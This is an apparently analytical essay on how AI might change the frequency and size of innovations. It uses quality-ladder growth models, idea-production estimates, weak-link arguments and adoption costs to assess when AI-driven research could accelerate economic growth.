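On a quality ladder, growth is aR ln γ/D. The single equation merges frequency and size in both its constant and its exponent, φ. The constant combines research productivity, a, with the log step, ln γ, and a suitable choice of units removes it. The exponent covers any later change in either. For a given amount of research, 1 − φ is the percentage by which innovations become rarer when A rises by 1%, plus the percentage by which their log steps shrink. If φ is zero, a 1% improvement in technology could make innovations 1% rarer or their log steps 1% smaller.

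Each of the earlier models implies a value of φ. (Li also uses the symbol φ, but only for spillovers between ladders.)

| Model | 1 − φ | φ in the earlier examples |
|---|---|---|
| Kortum | θ | −3 |
| Segerstrom | μ/ln γ | 0 with 25% steps, 0.45 with 50% steps |
| Li | ε × (1 − spillovers) | 0 with steps of any size |
| Howitt | 0 | 1 |

When φ is below 1, long-run growth is n/(1 − φ) in all of these models, so the single equation gives the same long-run growth rate as long as φ stays constant. In Segerstrom's model, φ changes if AI makes steps larger, because a 50% improvement adds no more difficulty than a 25% one. A forecaster who estimated φ from past data would miss this change.

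*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways to estimate the equation. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research input, which gives 1/(1 − φ) if both have grown steadily for a long time and researchers do not duplicate each other's work. For computer chips, 35% annual growth with research growing by about 7% a year implies a φ of about 0.8. For the whole US economy, estimates by Bloom and his co-authors imply a φ of about −2. These figures are uncertain even without separating frequency from size. Erdil and colleagues warn that available measures of research input often predict progress no better than assuming that research has no effect.

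### Partial and full automation

Aghion and colleagues add AI to the equation by dividing research into tasks, all of them essential. If AI takes over some of the tasks and then stops, growth eventually returns to its old rate, provided φ is below 1. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, long-run growth is

g = (growth in the number of researchers + growth from automation) / (1 − φ).

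Automation adds to growth here because the same researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

The economist Matt Clancy explains the result with a staircase in *What if we could automate invention?* Each step multiplies humanity's energy use by ten and takes twice as many inventor-years as the step before. If the number of inventors grows by 0.7% a year, it doubles in a century, and people climb one step per century. If machines also take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks each year, the number of people available for each remaining task grows by 3% a year, and a step takes only 23 years. A step still takes 23 years when machines do 99% of the tasks, because nobody can finish it until people have done the remaining 1%.

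Full automation is different because a richer economy can build more machines. If each step lets the economy build ten times as many machine inventors, and each step is twice as hard as the last, then each step takes a fifth as long as the one before. If the first step takes 100 years, the next three take 20 years, four years and less than one year. But if the number of machine inventors less than doubles with each step, progress slows down.

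The steps on Clancy's staircase are all the same size, so growth accelerates only because innovations become more frequent. Step size can still determine whether growth accelerates at all. In the single equation, with machines growing in line with technology, growth explodes if φ is above zero. In Segerstrom's model, this means that ln γ must be larger than μ, so an innovation must add more to log quality than to log difficulty. With μ = 0.223, 25% steps are on the boundary, 50% steps lead to an explosion, and 10% steps lead to a slowdown. If AI made many small discoveries, and each raised the difficulty of the next as much as a large one would, fully automating research would not be enough for an explosion. In Li's model, step size does not affect whether growth explodes.

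A one-time rise in frequency cannot change the condition in either model, but it does change when technology becomes infinite. In the simplest version of the equation, this happens after 1/(φ × initial growth rate) years. With φ = 0.5, that is 100 years if initial growth is 2% and ten years if it is 20%, whether the extra growth comes from frequency or size.

Aghion and his co-authors also describe how more frequent innovation could slow growth. In a model in their appendix, each innovation requires work by machines and then work by people. As the time the machines need approaches zero, the next innovation arrives almost immediately, so the reward for the human work falls toward zero. People stop doing that work, and growth tapers off.

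Larger steps would not have this effect. Suppose growth is 19% a year and the interest rate is 5%. Under Grossman and Helpman's pricing rule, each innovation is worth just over two weeks of sales if growth comes from two 10% improvements a year. If growth comes from one improvement every five years that makes the product 2.6 times as good, each is worth about two and a half years of sales.

### Feedback between industries

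In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study several research sectors that help one another. Better software can speed up chip research, for example, and better chips can speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research, which creates a second, economic feedback. Growth explodes if the two feedbacks together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of tasks in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, in which output heads toward infinity. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

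A one-time rise in the frequency or size of innovations would change the starting speed, and therefore the six-year figure. It would change the condition only if it also changed the strength of the feedbacks or the diminishing returns, as larger steps do in Segerstrom's model. The economic feedback may also be essential. Trammell and Korinek conclude in a survey that automating research might not transform growth by itself, but that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research.

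### Weak links

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects growth to accelerate more slowly. People with desktop computers now have about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive because they still have to decide what to calculate. Jones calls such tasks weak links and argues that growth will not accelerate much until machines can do the vast majority of them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites his calculation that replacing all cognitive labor would raise GDP by 19%.

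The formula behind such figures appears in a paper he wrote with Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)),

where σ measures how easily one task can make up for another. It is 0.5 for the harmonic mean and 1 for the geometric mean. They use 0.3. Software is about 2% of GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by only 0.9%. If cognitive work is a third of GDP, the gain from automating it is 19%. The result is sensitive to σ, since the same automation would raise output by 50% with σ = 0.5 and by 238% with σ = 0.75.

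Weak links limit how much even an enormous innovation can add. With σ = 0.3, doubling software productivity would provide four-fifths of the gain from making it infinite. Moderate improvements on many ladders are therefore worth much more than huge improvements on a few. Grossman and Helpman's model has no such limit because its buyers spend a constant share of their income on each product.

Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread through the economy. Their idea equation has φ = −2, and output pays for research, so automating production also makes research cheaper. They run the model with two sets of numbers:

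- If machines improve as they have in American private business, growth rises from 2.0% to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth is 4.2% at the start, 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks.

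The two cases differ mainly in how much an idea improves machines. When the stock of ideas grows by 1%, machines become 4.13% more productive at their tasks in the first case and 9.96% in the second. People become 0.5% more productive in both. The strength of the feedback is

Φ = (people's gain + machines' gain × capital share/(1 − capital share)) / (1 − φ).

Growth settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. With a capital share of about 36%, Φ is about 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. The steady rate for private business is 19% a year, but the economy approaches it so slowly that growth is still close to 2.5% in 2075.

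If the stock of ideas measures the number of innovations so far, the machines' gain measures the size of those innovations. A one-time, permanent increase in how often innovations occur then leaves Φ unchanged, but raising the machines' gain by less than 10% would move private business past the threshold. Size matters, as in Segerstrom's model, because research difficulty depends on the number of ideas and not on how good the machines are. Jones and Tonetti do not test that assumption.

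Their historical estimates are also fragile. They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over since 1920, and concluded that machines in private business had improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap falls to 0.1 points.

### When the product is enough

A forecaster can reasonably ignore the split. Growth depends on I ln γ, and past data on growth and research are enough to estimate how that product responds to more research. If Li's model is right, larger steps do not affect long-run growth. American history fits this view fairly well. Conversable Economist quotes Charles Jones observing that electrification, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet transformed the economy, yet income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Very large innovations may have been necessary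 just to maintain that rate.

Disagreements about AI and growth also depend little on the size of innovations. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two groups to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of a version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, because its author expects automation sooner. Knowing how soon machines will do nearly every task would improve these forecasts far more than measuring the average innovation.

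The product of innovation frequency and size alone leaves out several things a forecaster would want to know. Counts of papers and patents are among the earliest signs of AI's effect on research, but a rise in them points to faster growth only if innovations have not become proportionally smaller.

The single equation also sets no upper limit on the growth rate. If each innovation multiplies quality by γ and takes at least a time τ, the growth rate cannot exceed (ln γ)/τ. For example, if each innovation doubles quality and takes at least six months to test and build, quality can rise at most 4,096-fold in six years. That growth is very fast but still finite, so a singularity would require τ to keep shrinking or γ to keep growing.

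Measuring frequency and size separately also helps to distinguish a temporary surge in growth from a lasting rise. In the Segerstrom example, growth could double from 1% to 2% because research became twice as productive or because steps grew from 25% to 56%. Ten years later, growth would be 1.8% in the first case and 2.0% in the second, a difference that ordinary economic fluctuations would hide. Counting innovations would distinguish the two cases much sooner, because across 1,000 ladders there would at first be about 90 a year in the first case and 45 in the second. A count of about 45 would rule out a pure rise in frequency, but it would not show that the higher growth would last, since larger steps have only a temporary effect in Li's model.

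Finally, the split helps forecasters judge how uneven progress will be. With two 10% improvements a year on average, the chance of no progress on a ladder for five years is about 1 in 22,000. If the same growth comes from one 2.6-fold improvement every five years on average, the chance is 37%. Many fields mix both patterns. Erdil and colleagues show that the chess program Stockfish became more efficient through small gains from 2013 onward, apart from a large jump in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. A smooth trend fitted to the years before 2020 would have missed the jump, so Erdil and colleagues recommend statistical models that allow for both patterns.

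### Ten times as many innovations

Suppose a ladder used to have one 10% improvement every five years, and AI makes innovations ten times as frequent. Their frequency rises from 0.2 to 2 a year, but growth also depends on whether the size of each improvement changes.

| Size of step | Growth per year | Quality after ten years | Cost of one innovation, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (unchanged) | 19% | 6.7 times | One-eighth |
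| 1.9% | 3.8% | 1.46 times | One-fortieth |
| 0.96% | 1.9% | 1.21 times | One seventy-eighth |

The last column shows how low the cost of an innovation must fall before firms would pay for ten times as many. It assumes a 5% interest rate, a market of constant size and Grossman and Helpman's pricing rule. With 10% steps, each monopoly is worth about an eighth of what it was, because rivals replace it ten times as quickly. With 0.96% steps, its yearly profit is also much lower, so firms will keep innovating ten times as often only if AI cuts the cost of each innovation by almost 99%.

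Innovations could therefore become ten times as frequent without faster growth, but private firms would need extremely cheap research to sustain that rate. Where AI has reduced research costs only moderately, a tenfold rise in announced innovations would suggest that firms are counting smaller advances, or that someone other than the firms is paying for the research. If outsiders still made all the innovations, turnover among leading firms, and the job losses that come with it, would rise about tenfold in all three rows.

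The growth rates in the table also apply only to the first years. How long they last depends on how AI raises the frequency of innovation and on how quickly research becomes harder.

### Four changes compared

The next table compares four changes AI could make. The first two rows follow Kortum's model, the third compares Segerstrom's with Li's, and the fourth holds in all three models.

| Change | Frequency | Size | Near-term growth | Long-run growth |
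|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Jumps, then returns to its old level | Unchanged | Much faster | Unchanged, but quality ends up higher |
| Better attempts | Jumps, then returns to its old level | Unchanged | Much faster | Unchanged, but quality ends up higher |
| Larger steps | Segerstrom: unchanged. Li: falls | Rises | Faster | Segerstrom: faster. Li: unchanged |
| Faster-growing research input | Rises gradually | Unchanged | Almost unchanged at first | Faster while input keeps growing faster |

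Faster-growing research input has the smallest effect at first, but it is the only one of the four changes that raises long-run growth in all three models. Some of the other effects depend on the model. In Howitt's version, more attempts raise growth permanently. Better attempts can also mean larger steps if AI opens up richer areas of ideas or if trials are slow.

AI will probably cause several of these changes at once. Cheaper computing allows more attempts in the year prices fall, but if prices keep falling every year, research input also grows faster. The two effects look alike at first, but forecasters can separate them by checking whether the price of a given amount of research is still falling several years later.

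### The cost of adopting an improvement

All these calculations assume that users adopt every improvement at no cost, but a new version of a product may require new equipment, retraining and a few days of lost work. If these costs are similar for small and large improvements, many small ones are worth less to users than a few large ones.

Suppose installing a new version costs a business 2% of a year's output. On the coarse ladder, with one 10% improvement every five years, this comes to 0.4% of output a year. On the fine ladder, with two 0.96% improvements a year, installing every version would cost 4%. The business loses less if it installs every third version. It then spends 1.3% of its output on installation and loses another 1.0% because it is one version behind on average. Its total loss is 2.3%, about 1.9 percentage points more than on the coarse ladder.

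If a whole economy moved from coarse to fine steps over a decade, measured growth would be about 0.2 percentage points a year lower during that decade and would then return to its old rate. The loss does not keep growing because each version a business adopts includes the improvements from the versions it skipped.

Users cannot skip improvements in this way if each one has to be installed separately. A hospital, for example, might have to reorganize its operating rooms, laboratory and pharmacy one at a time. If each change costs 20% of a year's output and the interest rate is 5%, an improvement must raise annual output by at least 1% to be worth installing. A 10% improvement is well above this threshold, but a 0.96% improvement is just below it. Research that produced only improvements of the smaller size could yield many papers and patents without adding to growth.

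The Economic Innovation Group suggests three reasons why firms might fail to turn AI's ideas into growth. Ideas may be spreading more slowly from leading firms to the rest, slower workforce growth has reduced the number of new firms, and large companies may use political influence to keep competitors out. It also cites evidence that leading firms are pulling further ahead of others in productivity. That evidence concerns the spread of ideas in general and does not show that small improvements spread less than large ones.

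Some barriers could favor small steps. An established company has little reason to lobby against a rival's 1% improvement, but it is likely to fight one that would put it out of business. Large steps are therefore at a disadvantage where established firms can block competitors, although small steps are at a disadvantage where installation is expensive.

One reader of the Economic Innovation Group's article objects that AI changes how knowledge spreads, because one AI system can pass everything it has learned to another in seconds by copying its weights. Another suggests that office workers who lose their jobs to AI may start new companies, which would reverse the decline in new firms. The objection about copying is strong for software. When updates install automatically and staff notice no difference, adoption costs a business almost nothing, so a hundred small improvements are as good as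 one large one. The objection is weaker for physical work, because a factory can download a better design in seconds but still has to stop the production line to install a new machine.
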